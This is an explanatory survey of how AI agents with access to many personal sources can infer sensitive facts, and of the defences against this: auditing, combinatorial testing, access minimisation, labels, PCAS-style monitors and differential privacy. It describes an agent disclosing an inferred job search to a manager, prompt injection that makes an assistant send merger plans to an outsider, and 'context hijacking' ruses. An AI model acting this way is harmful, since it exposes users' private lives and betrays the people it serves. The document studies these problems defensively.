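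Jonsson and Krokhin's claim that every remaining case is coNP-complete depended on a conjecture by Feder and Vardi that had not yet been proved. The conjecture concerned constraint satisfaction problems, which ask whether one can assign values to variables so that every condition in a list holds. Feder and Vardi conjectured that each family of these problems with finitely many values and kinds of condition is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. Bulatov proved this in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs* (2017), and Zhuk proved it independently the same year, as *Constraint Satisfaction Problems over Finitely Bounded Homogeneous Structures* (2026) recounts. The division into easy and coNP-complete cases is now a theorem for every finite set of query types.

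### What a refusal reveals

The auditor described so far checks answers after they are released. An online auditor decides whether to answer each query as it arrives. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in 2005 that if an online auditor refuses whenever the true answer would expose a secret, the refusal itself can expose the secret.

Shmatikov presents an example by Nissim in which a user asks for the sum of three values, learns that it is 15, and then asks for the largest. If the largest were 7, the auditor could safely answer, because the user would not know which value was 7. If the largest were 5, all three would have to be 5, so the auditor would refuse. The user can therefore infer from a refusal that all three values are 5.

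Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's remedy is a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to answer a query without looking at the true answer. It considers the new query together with the earlier queries and answers, and refuses if answering would lead to a disclosure for any data consistent with them. The user could run the same procedure, so a refusal reveals nothing new. However, the auditor has to refuse more often. After giving the sum of three values, it must refuse to give their maximum, because the three might be equal and the maximum would then reveal them all. It must refuse even when the values are 3, 5 and 7 and the answer would be harmless.

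*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that calculates what each refusal reveals and counts that as information the user already has when it evaluates the next query. The method covers sums, maximums, minimums and deviations, and turns the calculation into a series of convex optimization problems, which computers can solve efficiently.

The same leak could affect a company assistant. Suppose a manager asks it about ten employees in turn, and it reports no sign that nine of them plan to leave but declines to discuss the tenth. The manager can guess that the tenth plans to leave. An assistant that declined the question for all ten would reveal nothing. Checking each reply separately would miss some disclosures because they emerge only from two or more responses, which Lahjouji and Colaco call composition.

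### Many slightly wrong answers

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that adding small errors to every answer does not protect a database that answers too many questions. Their database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people. A user can name any group and ask how many of its members have a 1, and the database adds an error to each count. If the errors stay well below √*n*, an attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database in polynomial time. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, so an error of a few people in a count of several thousand would not prevent this.

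The attacker asks about many random groups and searches for any set of bits that fits all the answers, allowing for the errors in them. Suppose a candidate set is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 people. A random group contains about half of those 1,000, and the mistakes cancel only partly, so the candidate's count typically differs from the true one by around 16. If the errors in the answers never exceed 5, the candidate will soon fail to fit one. Any candidate that fits the answers for enough groups must be right about nearly everyone.

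Sources that look vague to a reviewer individually can therefore be precise together. But the attack requires many suitably overlapping answers, roughly as many as there are people or more. A personal calendar and mailbox seldom supply thousands of overlapping counts about the same secrets. A company assistant that answers statistical questions about staff all day is closer to Dinur and Nissim's model.

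### What the reviewer would have to know

All these audits start from a list of what the user already knows. Dobkin and colleagues built such a list into their model and showed how much a user's inferences depend on it. In their donor database, the sugar industry's total exceeds the Northeast's by $30,000. Each group has three donors and they share two, so the third sugar donor gave $30,000 more than the third northeastern donor. Someone who already knows that this northeastern donor gave $60,000 can work out from the two totals alone that the sugar donor gave $90,000.

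Prior knowledge also weakens protective rules. Suppose every query must sum exactly *k* values, no two queries may share more than *r* of them, and the user already knows *l* of the values. Dobkin and colleagues proved that the user then needs at least 1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r* queries to learn a new one. If each query sums ten values and any two queries share at most one, a user who knows none of the values needs at least ten queries. For a user who knows five, the guaranteed minimum falls to five queries. A limit of nine queries per user therefore stops the first user from learning a value, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stops the second.

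An agent's prior knowledge includes everything its model learned in training and, if it can search, whatever is on the web. Nobody has a list of this knowledge. To rule out an inference, a reviewer would have to know which outside facts could complete it, including facts that nobody has published yet. This open-world problem arises even with one source. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a borrower who gives a lender her name and address. The lender's agent combines these with general knowledge about names and places to infer that she is a woman in a small town. A review limited to combinations of sources would miss this inference, because the loan form is a single source.

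Refusing to connect a source may not help if the agent can reach the same conclusion another way. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions a company that inferred the rhythms of a city's infrastructure without access to the underlying dataset.

Sources also change after someone approves them. A mailbox that held only newsletters in March may hold a diagnosis in June. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's memory may later combine stored information in ways nobody foresaw, so a review would have to consider earlier sessions as well as current accounts. The set of readable sources can also widen by accident, without an attacker. Tallam reports a case from a production business platform where a login gateway was supposed to confine each user to one workspace. When the gateway failed to link a session to the workspace, it silently switched to broader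 access, and users could reach resources outside their intended limits. The engineers fixed the fault by making the request fail whenever the link failed, but until then any review based on the intended sources would have missed the additional resources users could reach.

Some inferences may leave nothing for a later review to find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that under European and Indian data protection law an inference about a person is personal data, so an organization must know what its agents infer. The paper acknowledges that these duties depend on the inference being explicit enough to find. An agent that treats the borrower differently without writing down "woman in a small town" would leave no record of the inference.

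### How much of this applies to agents

The hardness results are about the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem means that no efficient method works for every set of yes/no sums, but the sums in an actual database may still be easy to check. Software often solves large satisfiability problems that come from real applications. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor of sums on a large database can answer most queries.

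The formal results also concern a different kind of system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts the analogy between databases and agents in principle, because in both settings a user can combine permitted accesses into knowledge that nobody permitted. But the database results assume a fixed dataset and statistical queries, while an agent combines changing outputs from many tools by reasoning in ordinary language. The paper concludes that query auditing and added noise "do not translate directly" to such agents. The proofs of hardness do not translate directly either, because a coNP-completeness theorem requires an exact definition of when answers determine a secret, and no such definition exists for when a lunch, a contact card and a web search amount to a job search.

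Reviewing agents without error on every possible source is at least as hard as the problem Kleinberg and colleagues studied, because a connected spreadsheet could contain the same sums. This rules out only a perfect checker. The approximate auditor shows that a reviewer can stay safe by sometimes refusing harmless requests.

Computational hardness also limits the agent. If establishing that certain answers expose a secret takes exponential time, an agent with the same answers cannot easily establish it either. In practice, agents mostly draw inferences that a language model can reach in a few steps, and another model could look for those. The agent still has some advantage, because it needs to find only one damaging inference, while a reviewer who promises full coverage has to find them all. The agent can also act on a plausible guess, and it may happen to know a fact that makes a hard problem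 easy.

The open-world problem is the most serious part of the case because it would remain even if there were few combinations and each were easy to check. A reviewer with unlimited time and computing power would still not know what will arrive in the mailbox next month or what someone will post online. The reviewer therefore cannot guarantee in advance that an agent will never infer, for example, a user's illness. The problem is a weaker objection to a reviewer who promises only to check the current sources for signs of illness and to check again when they change.

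## The case that review can cover the combinations that matter

Most of the 84 working years needed to review every combination of twenty sources would be spent on combinations that reveal nothing anyone minds. Reviewers can instead start from the conclusions that would do harm, such as that someone is ill, pregnant or looking for a job, and check whether the sources support any of them. AERIE, a 1990s research project at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, took this approach to finding inferences in databases. According to Ashby and colleagues, its users had to name each fact they wanted to protect, and the software then searched for ways to infer it.

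### One test for each conclusion

As long as extra evidence never removes support for a conclusion, one test of all twenty sources together is enough to rule it out. For each conclusion on the list, the reviewer asks a human or machine judge whether the twenty sources together support it. If the judge says no, the reviewer can rule out that conclusion for every smaller combination of those sources too.

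If the full collection supports a conclusion, the reviewer can find out why by removing sources one at a time. The reviewer leaves a source out if the rest still support the conclusion, and otherwise puts it back. The sources that remain are a minimal supporting set, which in the expense case consists of the calendar, the contacts and the search history.

With twenty sources, this takes one test of the full collection and at most twenty removals. Checking 200 conclusions therefore takes at most 200 × 21 = 4,200 tests. At ten minutes each, that is 700 hours, or about four months' work. If the sources support only 30 of the 200 conclusions, 800 tests are enough. A twenty-first source adds more than a million combinations, but the reviewer needs at most 200 tests to check whether it makes any more of the listed conclusions possible.

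The removals find only one minimal set of sources. By Sperner's bound there could be 184,756 such sets, so disconnecting one source from the set the reviewer found may leave the conclusion possible through another. A reviewer can block conclusions without listing every set by starting with nothing connected, adding sources in order of usefulness, and leaving out any source that would make a listed conclusion possible. For 200 conclusions this takes at most 4,000 tests, and the connected sources support none of those conclusions. In the expense case, a user who added the search history last would lose only the search history.

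Lin proposed a related method for databases in 1989. Ashby and colleagues illustrate it with four sensitive collections of items: ABC, ACF, DFYZ and EFGH. Each collection contains A or F, so restricting those two items is enough to prevent anyone from assembling any of the four in full. Restricting C and F also works. The owner of the data still has to say which collections are sensitive.

These procedures fail if extra evidence can remove support, as the work mailbox did in the expense case. A partial remedy is for the reviewer to ask whether any part of the sources would support a conclusion on its own, rather than whether all of them together do. Adding sources can never change that answer from yes to no, because the part that justified the yes is still present. One test per conclusion is then enough again, but the judge's task is harder, because it has to notice that three records suggest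 a job search even though a fourth gives a different explanation for them.

### A bank of 128 questions

In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) tried a fixed list of 128 questions on the public records of sixteen invented companies. The records are published documents rather than connected accounts, but the method is the same. The questions are ones a competitor or investor might ask, such as who owns the company, whether it is planning an acquisition and how many months of cash it has left. Each company has a full set of private facts and 18 months of public material. Of the 2,048 question-company pairs, 1,842 have a usable answer.

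The usual way to score such a test is to count correct answers. Al Ameen shows that this mixes up three quantities. Let *L* be the share of pairings whose answer the record supports, *RA* the share of those supported answers that a reader gets right, and *G* the share of all pairings that the reader gets right without any support, by luck. Then:

accuracy = L × RA + G

If a record supports 40 of 100 answers, and a reader gets 30 of those right and correctly guesses another 20, the accuracy is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.5. A reader who correctly guessed 50 answers from a record that supports none would get the same score. A reviewer wants to know *L*, the share of answers the record supports. Al Ameen calls *L* the record's leakage rate, but in studies of agents, "leakage rate" means how often an agent discloses a sensitive conclusion that its task did not need.

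Four language models and two versions of Al Ameen's own analyser, which runs on a laptop without a language model, took the test. On 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six systems gave a correct answer about any company. Always guessing the most common answer to each question got 479 of the 1,842 pairings right. The analyser, when allowed to guess, got 512 right, but 465 of those were guesses. In 359 of the 465, the correct answer was "no" to a question such as whether an acquisition is pending. Companies do not announce that no acquisition is pending, so the record held no evidence either way.

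Guessing works even better for people than for companies. Al Ameen repeated the exercise with 97 questions about sixteen invented individuals, and the most common answer was fully correct 52.7% of the time, up from 26.0% for companies. A correct answer from a model is therefore weak evidence that a user's accounts support it. A reviewer can screen out many guesses by asking each question again with no sources connected and checking whether the answer changes.

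Al Ameen did not measure *L* itself, because someone would have to judge every pairing by hand. The 56 unanswered questions are only an upper limit on how many cannot be answered from the records. That limit was 61 before one more reader joined.

### What a failed test proves

A judge may also miss conclusions that the sources do support. To measure this, Al Ameen took twenty questions that no reader had answered correctly and wrote the answers, 235 facts, plainly into news articles. The four language models each recovered between 120 and 171 of the facts, although the scoring program could not determine whether another 46 to 64 answers from each model were correct. The analyser recovered 188 after Al Ameen had adapted it to these articles. When another model restated the facts in new wording, the analyser recovered 38 of 233 and gave no answer for 169, so a reviewer who trusted it would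 have cleared 169 conclusions that the articles stated outright.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with real people's posts. Their software infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from a person's writing, and traces each inference to particular posts. On Reddit histories it got age or sex right 84.6% of the time, typically citing about 3% of the person's comments. They then deleted the cited comments for 30 Reddit users whose attributes the software had inferred correctly. The software still got 73.3% of the attributes right, because other comments revealed the same information. They warn that a failure to recover an attribute does not show that nobody could infer it. They used GPT-4o throughout, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

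Deleting the same number of random comments lowered the success rate to 88.3%. Deleting a few random comments from a long history should rarely matter, so some of the drop is probably noise in the test. A reviewer should repeat each test before relying on its result.

Al Ameen's results suggest that asking a model which sources it used is unreliable, though it would be quicker than removing sources. When models backed correct answers with exact quotations, the quotations established the answer in only 3% of cases for the worst model and 65% for the best. The rates rose to between 48% and 90% when the records included articles that stated more of the answers.

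Protection against one program may not work against another, either. In another experiment, Al Ameen deleted about 2.6 records per invented person to hide when they woke up and went to bed. The targeted program fell from 21 correct answers out of 32 to 13, while a second program, which Al Ameen had held in reserve, fell only from 16 to 15.

A reviewer can reduce these errors by using several strong models and testing again whenever a better one appears. To predict what a particular agent will infer, the reviewer can reasonably use the agent's own model, but the person who receives the agent's report may have a stronger one.

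### What the list leaves out

Conclusion-first testing protects only the conclusions that someone thought to list. A privacy office's list could easily miss a case like Kahana's engineer, whose quiet commit history and visits to a page on equity vesting suggest a resignation. A broad entry such as "anything about the user's health" helps somewhat because it covers more than a list of illnesses, but it is harder for a judge to apply consistently. The open-world problem also remains, since a test uses only the facts available on the day it is run.

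The list also gets longer when the review has to protect the other people who appear in a user's mailbox. Checking 200 conclusions about each of 50 people would need 10,000 first tests. That is a lot of work for a human reviewer but not for software, and the number does not double with each new source.

### Covering every pair in eight tests

Another argument for review is that most interactions may involve only a few sources. Software testers rely on a similar idea. A program with twenty on/off settings has more than a million configurations, and testers cannot try them all, so they use a covering array, a small set of tests in which every small group of settings takes every possible pattern of values.

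Five tests cover every pair of the four sources in the expense case:

| Test | Bank | Calendar | Contacts | Search history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

For any two columns, the tests cover all four combinations: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. Test 2 also happens to reveal the job search.

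Eight tests do the same for twenty sources. In the first test, every source is off. Each source is on in four of the other seven tests, and no two sources have the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, so this works for up to 35 sources. Any two of these choices share at least one test, so every pair of sources is on together at least once. Because the choices differ, each source in a pair is also on in some test where the other is off.

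Covering arrays are useful when one source can explain away evidence from another; otherwise, a single test with every source on is enough. Because the work mailbox explains the lunch, catching the job-search inference requires a test with the calendar, contacts and search history on and the mailbox off. That pattern involves four sources, and would involve five if another source also explained the lunch.

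Larger patterns need more tests, but still far fewer than a million. Twenty sources have 4,845 groups of four, each with 16 on/off patterns, for 77,520 patterns in total. A random test includes any given pattern with probability 1/16, so the expected number still missing after *N* random tests is 77,520 × (15/16)ᴺ. This falls below one at *N* = 175, so some set of 175 tests must cover every pattern. The same calculation gives 935 tests for all patterns of six sources. Checking 200 conclusions in each of those 935 tests takes 187,000 judgments, which software making one per second would finish in a little over two days.

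### Do inferences behave like software faults?

The case for testing combinations of no more than six factors comes from studies that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) carried out between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors triggered most software failures, and that failures requiring three or more were progressively rarer. A two-factor fault might appear only when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2, for example. NIST's *Our Research Program* puts the maximum at six factors across thousands of failure reports, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes failures in much the same terms. Testing only pairs of factors is not enough, because LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which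 pairwise testing could find from 50% to 97% of faults.

If no failure involves more than *t* factors, then testing every pattern of *t* factors is about as good as testing everything. NIST calls tests of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason". NIST also reports that in several studies these tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This partly answers the concern that faults involving more factors exist but never trigger, and so never appear in failure reports.

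Inferences may not follow the same pattern. Programmers write the conditions in a program, and most conditions mention only a few variables, but nobody writes the conditions for an inference. Evidence can accumulate from many weak signs, as in one of Khan and colleagues' cases, where remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life together suggested a low income. As a rough estimate from their Reddit data, 3% of an average history of 450 comments is about 13 comments, more than twice NIST's maximum. The software may have cited more comments than it needed, but it often cited too few, since a model given only the cited comments inferred the attribute correctly 51.9% of the time.

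All those comments came from a single Reddit account, however, so the interaction order is one when counted by source. There could therefore be a ceiling on the number of sources an inference needs, even if it needs dozens of individual facts. A reviewer who switches whole sources on and off would still catch such inferences, provided that the judge can read everything in each source. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies combinatorial testing to models that answer questions about images, makes a similar point about what counts as a factor. If the two factors are the image variant and the text variant, covering all pairs means testing every image variant with every text variant. Describing each variant by its type and level allows fewer tests, but they are then guaranteed to cover only interactions among a few of those features.

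No study has yet measured how many sources it takes to draw inferences from people's real accounts. Until one does, reviewers with limited time can reasonably stop testing at combinations of six sources, though they could miss inferences that require more.

### Searching only the combinations that connect

Reviewers can also skip combinations whose parts have no way to interact. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, did this on a large scale for MCP tools, the individual actions that an MCP server offers to an agent. Some tools are harmless separately but unsafe in sequence. Their program, SCAN-MCP, looks for such sequences as follows:

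1. It locates the code behind each tool. A language model then labels the kinds of input the tool accepts and the effects it can have, using a fixed list of types.
2. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, a model decides whether the first could pass data to the second or make it possible for the second to run. Each yes becomes a link in a graph.
3. Ordinary code searches the graph for chains that start with untrusted input and end with an effect on the server or the network. A chain may have at most four tools, may not repeat one, and must pass data at least once.
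4. A model drafts a test for each surviving candidate, with the effect that it expects. Analysts can then run the test on an isolated machine.

A server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs, but 185,262 ordered sequences of two to four tools. The pairs are easy to check, and in a sample of 100 servers, 79% of the decisions about links between tools were rejections. If each link independently had a 21% chance of surviving, fewer than 1% of four-tool sequences would keep all three links.

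Zha and colleagues ran the program on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. It reported 27,123 possible flaws, 8,422 of which involved chains of tools. Analysts tried to reproduce all 150 reports from the 100-server sample and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. When they ran only the last tool of each confirmed chain, the effect never appeared, so these flaws depended on the combination.

The 83% confirmation rate measures precision, the share of reports that are right, but not recall, the share of real flaws that the program finds. Zha and colleagues provide some evidence about recall by switching off the filters that discard poorly supported proposals. The program then made 519 reports on the same servers, and analysts confirmed 168, including all of the original 124. The filters had therefore removed 44 real flaws, eight of them chains. The servers contain at least 168 real flaws,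 but nobody knows how many both versions missed. The sample also underrepresents large servers. Those with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the chain reports overall but none of the 20 that the analysts checked.

Across all servers, 40.5% of the reported chains had two tools, 33.7% had three and 25.8% had four, the most the search allowed. The shares fall much more slowly with length than in NIST's figures for software failures, which suggests that a search with a higher limit would find more chains.

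SCAN-MCP does not solve the problem of connected accounts. It links tools only within one server, but a user's mailbox, calendar and bank record often sit behind different servers. It also checks for unsafe flows of data and commands, not for inferences. An agent that reads a calendar and a contact list can combine them in its own reasoning, even if no data passes between the two tools. Because the agent can do this with any sources it reads, a graph of possible data flows would link every pair and rule out no combinations. A graph for inferences would need links based on content, such as linking keys.

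### Database schemas and the data inside them

Database designers built tools of this kind in the 1990s. A database's schema lists its tables, their columns and how they connect. Suppose the link between clients and the projects they pay for is secret, but anyone can see which manager runs each project and which client each manager serves. If every manager serves only one client, anyone can work out which client pays for each project. DISSECT, a prototype from SRI International, searched schemas for pairs of tables that, like clients and projects here, were connected by two routes with different levels of secrecy. The user decided whether the two routes meant the same thing, and the program could then restrict columns to close the less secret route, taking into account the drawbacks of each restriction.

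Ashby and colleagues report that Merlin, the search program from the AERIE project, was known to miss real inferences, and that restricting one item could open a new inference path elsewhere. They considered a general solution impossible and thought each existing tool was too specialized to handle every kind of inference.

Yip and Levitt point out in *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System* that schemas also leave out patterns that exist only in the data. For example, one query might return the salaries of everyone in a legal department, without names, and show that they are all $90,000. If a second query returns the names of the department's senior lawyers, the user knows what each of them earns, although nothing in the schema ties salary to department. Yip and Levitt's prototype caught inferences like this by storing each user's queries and results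 and comparing every new query with the old ones. They say this inevitably takes a lot of computation and is practical mainly when users retrieve a small part of the database. It would therefore be less practical for an agent that reads a whole mailbox. The mailbox's schema is not much help either, since it has fields for the sender, date and subject but none for a diagnosis.

### Forbidding named combinations

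Once a reviewer knows that a combination is dangerous, a simple rule can forbid it. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized such a rule for analysts who advise competing companies. The rule sorts companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks and oil companies, and lets an analyst see the data of at most one company in each class. A new analyst can start with any company. After reading about Oil Company A, the analyst may still read about a bank, but not about Oil Company B. The system has to record what each analyst has read, because that history determines which requests are allowed.

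The rule blocks any combination that includes two competitors, so nobody has to review the combinations one by one. With three classes of three companies each, it leaves 27 ways to choose one company from every class. The rule also restricts writing, because otherwise an analyst could copy facts about Oil Company A into a bank's file, where a colleague who works with Oil Company B could read them.

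Brewer and Nash explicitly set inference aside. They let analysts read disguised information about any company, on the assumption that the disguise works. Their classes also forbid pairs, while inferring the job search depends on three sources. A suitable rule for that case would let the agent use any two of the calendar, contacts and search history, but not all three.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* has this form, but it is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists these as processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally.

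A similar rule for inferences would be easy to enforce, but it would block useful tasks that need all three sources. It would also have to apply across sessions, because an agent with memory could otherwise read the calendar and contacts on Monday and the search history on Tuesday.

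## The case for controlling data and outputs instead of reviewing inferences

A rule against a named combination of data works only after someone has found that combination. A third camp would instead limit what the agent can read and where its outputs can go, so that the limits apply even to inferences nobody has anticipated. For example, an agent that never opens someone's search history can't use it to infer that they are looking for a job. If the agent does read the history, it still can't tell their manager what it inferred as long as nothing based on the history can reach the manager.

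### Giving the agent less to combine

Cutting an agent's access from twenty sources to the four a task needs reduces the possible combinations of two or more sources from about a million to 11. This is a form of data minimization, the principle of using only the data a purpose requires.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this approach for personal assistants that talk to outside services. The user's data is a list of fields, such as a name, a phone number and a diagnosis. One language model, the minimizer, reads all the fields and the user's task, then picks the fields the task needs. A second model talks to the outside service and sees only those fields. The minimizer picks them before the conversation starts, so the service cannot influence the choice. Only the user can widen the task later.

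Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design against "context hijacking", in which the service invents a reason for the assistant to share more. In one example, the service claims that aliens are invading and that it needs the user's data to save Earth. An ordinary assistant running on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% under such an attack. With the minimizer, it protected 97% under attack.

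The users in this test were synthetic, and each conversation was one question and one answer. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) points out that the design has no formal bound on leaks over many rounds and no way to remove stored information. Its definition of private data also applies to each field separately, so two fields that are harmless individually can both pass even if they reveal something together.

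*PRISM* (2026) reports that most agents receive every tool on every connected server for a whole session, and it describes a way to narrow this access. The system learns a set of roles from records of earlier tasks, and a router assigns each new task to a role based on the task's description. The roles carried 78.3% fewer privileges than full access, and the potential damage from a hijacked agent fell to 15.9% of its original level. Agents completed 78.2% of their tasks, though some of the tasks that failed might have failed with full access too.

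A task sometimes has no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 accounts, at least two sets of permissions were each sufficient, and none could be reduced. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Suppose an agent could find a free afternoon by reading either the calendar or the mailbox. Either choice satisfies the principle of least privilege, but the mailbox probably supports many more inferences when the agent combines it with a bank record.

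Someone also has to work out, from a request in ordinary language, what the task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem. For example, the request "Process my expenses" leaves unclear whether the agent should open the contacts to identify a lunch guest.

Minimization by source fails when the task needs every source in a supporting set, because withholding any of them would also prevent the agent from doing its job. Qiao and colleagues built their benchmark from such cases. There, the agent would need narrower access within each source, such as only to calendar entries that match a charge, or a limit on what it does with the data afterwards.

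### Labels that follow the data

One such limit is a label on each source that lists who may receive its contents. Anything the agent derives from several sources inherits all their restrictions, so only people on every list may receive it. Lahjouji and Colaco argued for labels of this kind.

Suppose the restaurant charge in the expense case is on a company card, and the agent reads the four sources in this order:

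| Source | Who may receive it | Who may receive what the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Card statement | User, manager, finance staff | User, manager, finance staff |
| Calendar | User, manager, teammates | User, manager |
| Contacts | User | User |
| Search history | User | User |

The agent can still send a report to the manager after reading the card statement and the calendar, but not after opening the contacts. The labels would therefore have stopped the report that mentioned the job search, even though nobody had listed that conclusion as sensitive. They would also have stopped a plain list of expenses from the same agent, because a label system of this kind tracks what the agent has read and can't determine which parts influenced a particular sentence.

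Restrictions accumulate quickly as an agent combines sources. Suppose a colleague has an 80% chance of being allowed to see any one source, independently of the others. The chance that they are allowed to see a result is then about 33% if it is based on five sources and about 1% if it is based on twenty. Memory makes this worse, because a note the agent wrote in March from six sources passes all six sets of restrictions to anything that uses it in June.

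Someone must therefore be able to lower a label, which security researchers call declassification. The agent can't have this power, because a mistaken or hijacked agent could then release anything. A sensible rule would let people lift only the restrictions that protect them. In the expense case, the user could read the finished report and release it, or notice the remark about the job search and refuse. The user has a weaker claim to release a friend's email that the agent has also read.

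A small program could do some of this work. If it copied only the date, merchant and amount of each charge straight from the card statement, nothing from the search history could get into its output. The user could approve the program once instead of checking every report.

Labels can also carry probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns a probability to each starting fact and uses the agent's recorded steps to calculate how likely a result is to be sensitive. This could let through a report that almost certainly contains nothing private. But someone has to supply the starting probabilities, and nobody has measured them for a personal mailbox.

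### Rules about what an action depends on

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called PCAS that enforces restrictions from outside the language model. It records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph and links each event to the later ones it could have influenced. When the agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, the monitor follows the links backward to find everything the action depends on. It checks this history against rules written in Datalog, a logic language, and either allows the action or blocks it and gives the agent a reason.

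The rules can cover combinations of data. One rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends on both untrusted and sensitive data, but allows either kind alone. Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule on an assistant that read a file with hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider. The assistant sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a written warning in its prompt, and in none when the rule was in force. It still completed a legitimate task every time under the rule.

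A user could write a similar rule to block any message to the manager that depends on the calendar, the contacts and the search history together. Like Brewer and Nash's wall, the rule would take account of what the agent had already read. It could make an exception for reports the user has approved.

In a later version of the paper, which renames the system FORGE, rules can also add up quantities, so a rule could cap the number of private sources behind any outgoing message. A cap of two would block every message that used all three sources behind the job-search inference, without anyone having to name that inference. It would not stop an agent that inferred the job search from a location history and the search history alone, and it would block any harmless message that drew on three private sources.

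PCAS's best-known result, a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%, comes from a small test of customer service that did not cover inference. Palumbo and colleagues chose six tasks that were likely to provoke violations, such as a customer pressing for a refund that the airline's policy forbids. They ran each task five times on each of three models. The agents passed 43 of 90 trials with the policy in their prompts and 84 of 90 with the PCAS monitor. Two cancellation tasks account for 28 of the 41 additional passes. In the six remaining failures, the agent broke no rule but made some other mistake, such as leaving a passenger off a booking.

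The guarantee also depends on the rules being correct, because the monitor would enforce a mistaken rule just as strictly. In the first version, one rule mistakenly blocked any cancellation when the customer gave an accidental booking as the reason. According to the later version, the airline's policy allows such a cancellation in some cases, such as within 24 hours of booking.

Tallam credits PCAS with a way to check authorization whenever an agent retrieves data and to record the whole workflow, but not with solving aggregation inference. That seems right, because a rule that states which sources a message depends on can't by itself determine what the message implies.

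### A privacy budget

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results, whatever else they know. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ only in one person's record, and let *M* be a procedure that adds randomness to its answers. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

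The person's record can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and its assistant reports how many of them have used a counseling service. Adding random noise to the count, typically two or three people, gives ε = 0.5. The count is still useful, but a reader can learn very little from it about any one employee.

When the database publishes several results, their ε values add up, because the likelihood ratios multiply. Twenty releases at 0.5 each give a total of 10. In the table, an observer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular employee has used the service. The last column shows how high the releases could raise that estimate in the worst case.

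| Releases at ε = 0.5 | Total ε | Bound on the likelihood ratio | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 11% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

After twenty releases the guarantee still holds, but it rules out almost nothing. Actual releases usually reveal less than the bound allows. With more refined rules, the total grows more slowly over many small releases, but there is a small chance that the bound fails. These rules hardly help with twenty releases of this size. The owner of a database can instead set a limit on the total and stop answering when it is reached.

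A budget of this kind avoids the open-world problem, because its bound holds regardless of outside knowledge. It also doesn't require a list of combinations. For a company assistant that answers statistical questions about staff, such a budget is probably the best protection available against attacks like Dinur and Nissim's.

Differential privacy doesn't suit an agent that reads one person's mail. It makes results nearly the same whatever a person's record contains, but a personal assistant is useful only if its answers depend heavily on its user's data. If the assistant had to answer yes or no to whether its user has a lunch on Tuesday, with ε = 0.5, it could be right at most 62% of the time. Being right 99% of the time takes ε = 4.6, and twenty answers at that level add up to ε = 92. Bagdasarian and colleagues similarly reject local differential privacy because it adds noise to each user's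 own data whether or not the task calls for that data.

Even a perfectly protected statistic can support an inference about someone. If a study shows that people who read up on non-compete clauses usually resign within months, an agent can apply the finding to its user, even if the user was not in the study. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) also lists differential privacy among the protections that cannot fully address harms from aggregation.

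### Checking each message before it leaves

Another option is to let the agent read and infer freely but control what it sends. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a standard for this. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

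In the expense case, the agent sends a manager information about an employee so that the company can repay the cost of a meal. The price of the meal fits those terms, but the employee's career plans do not, whether the agent found them written down or inferred them from four sources.

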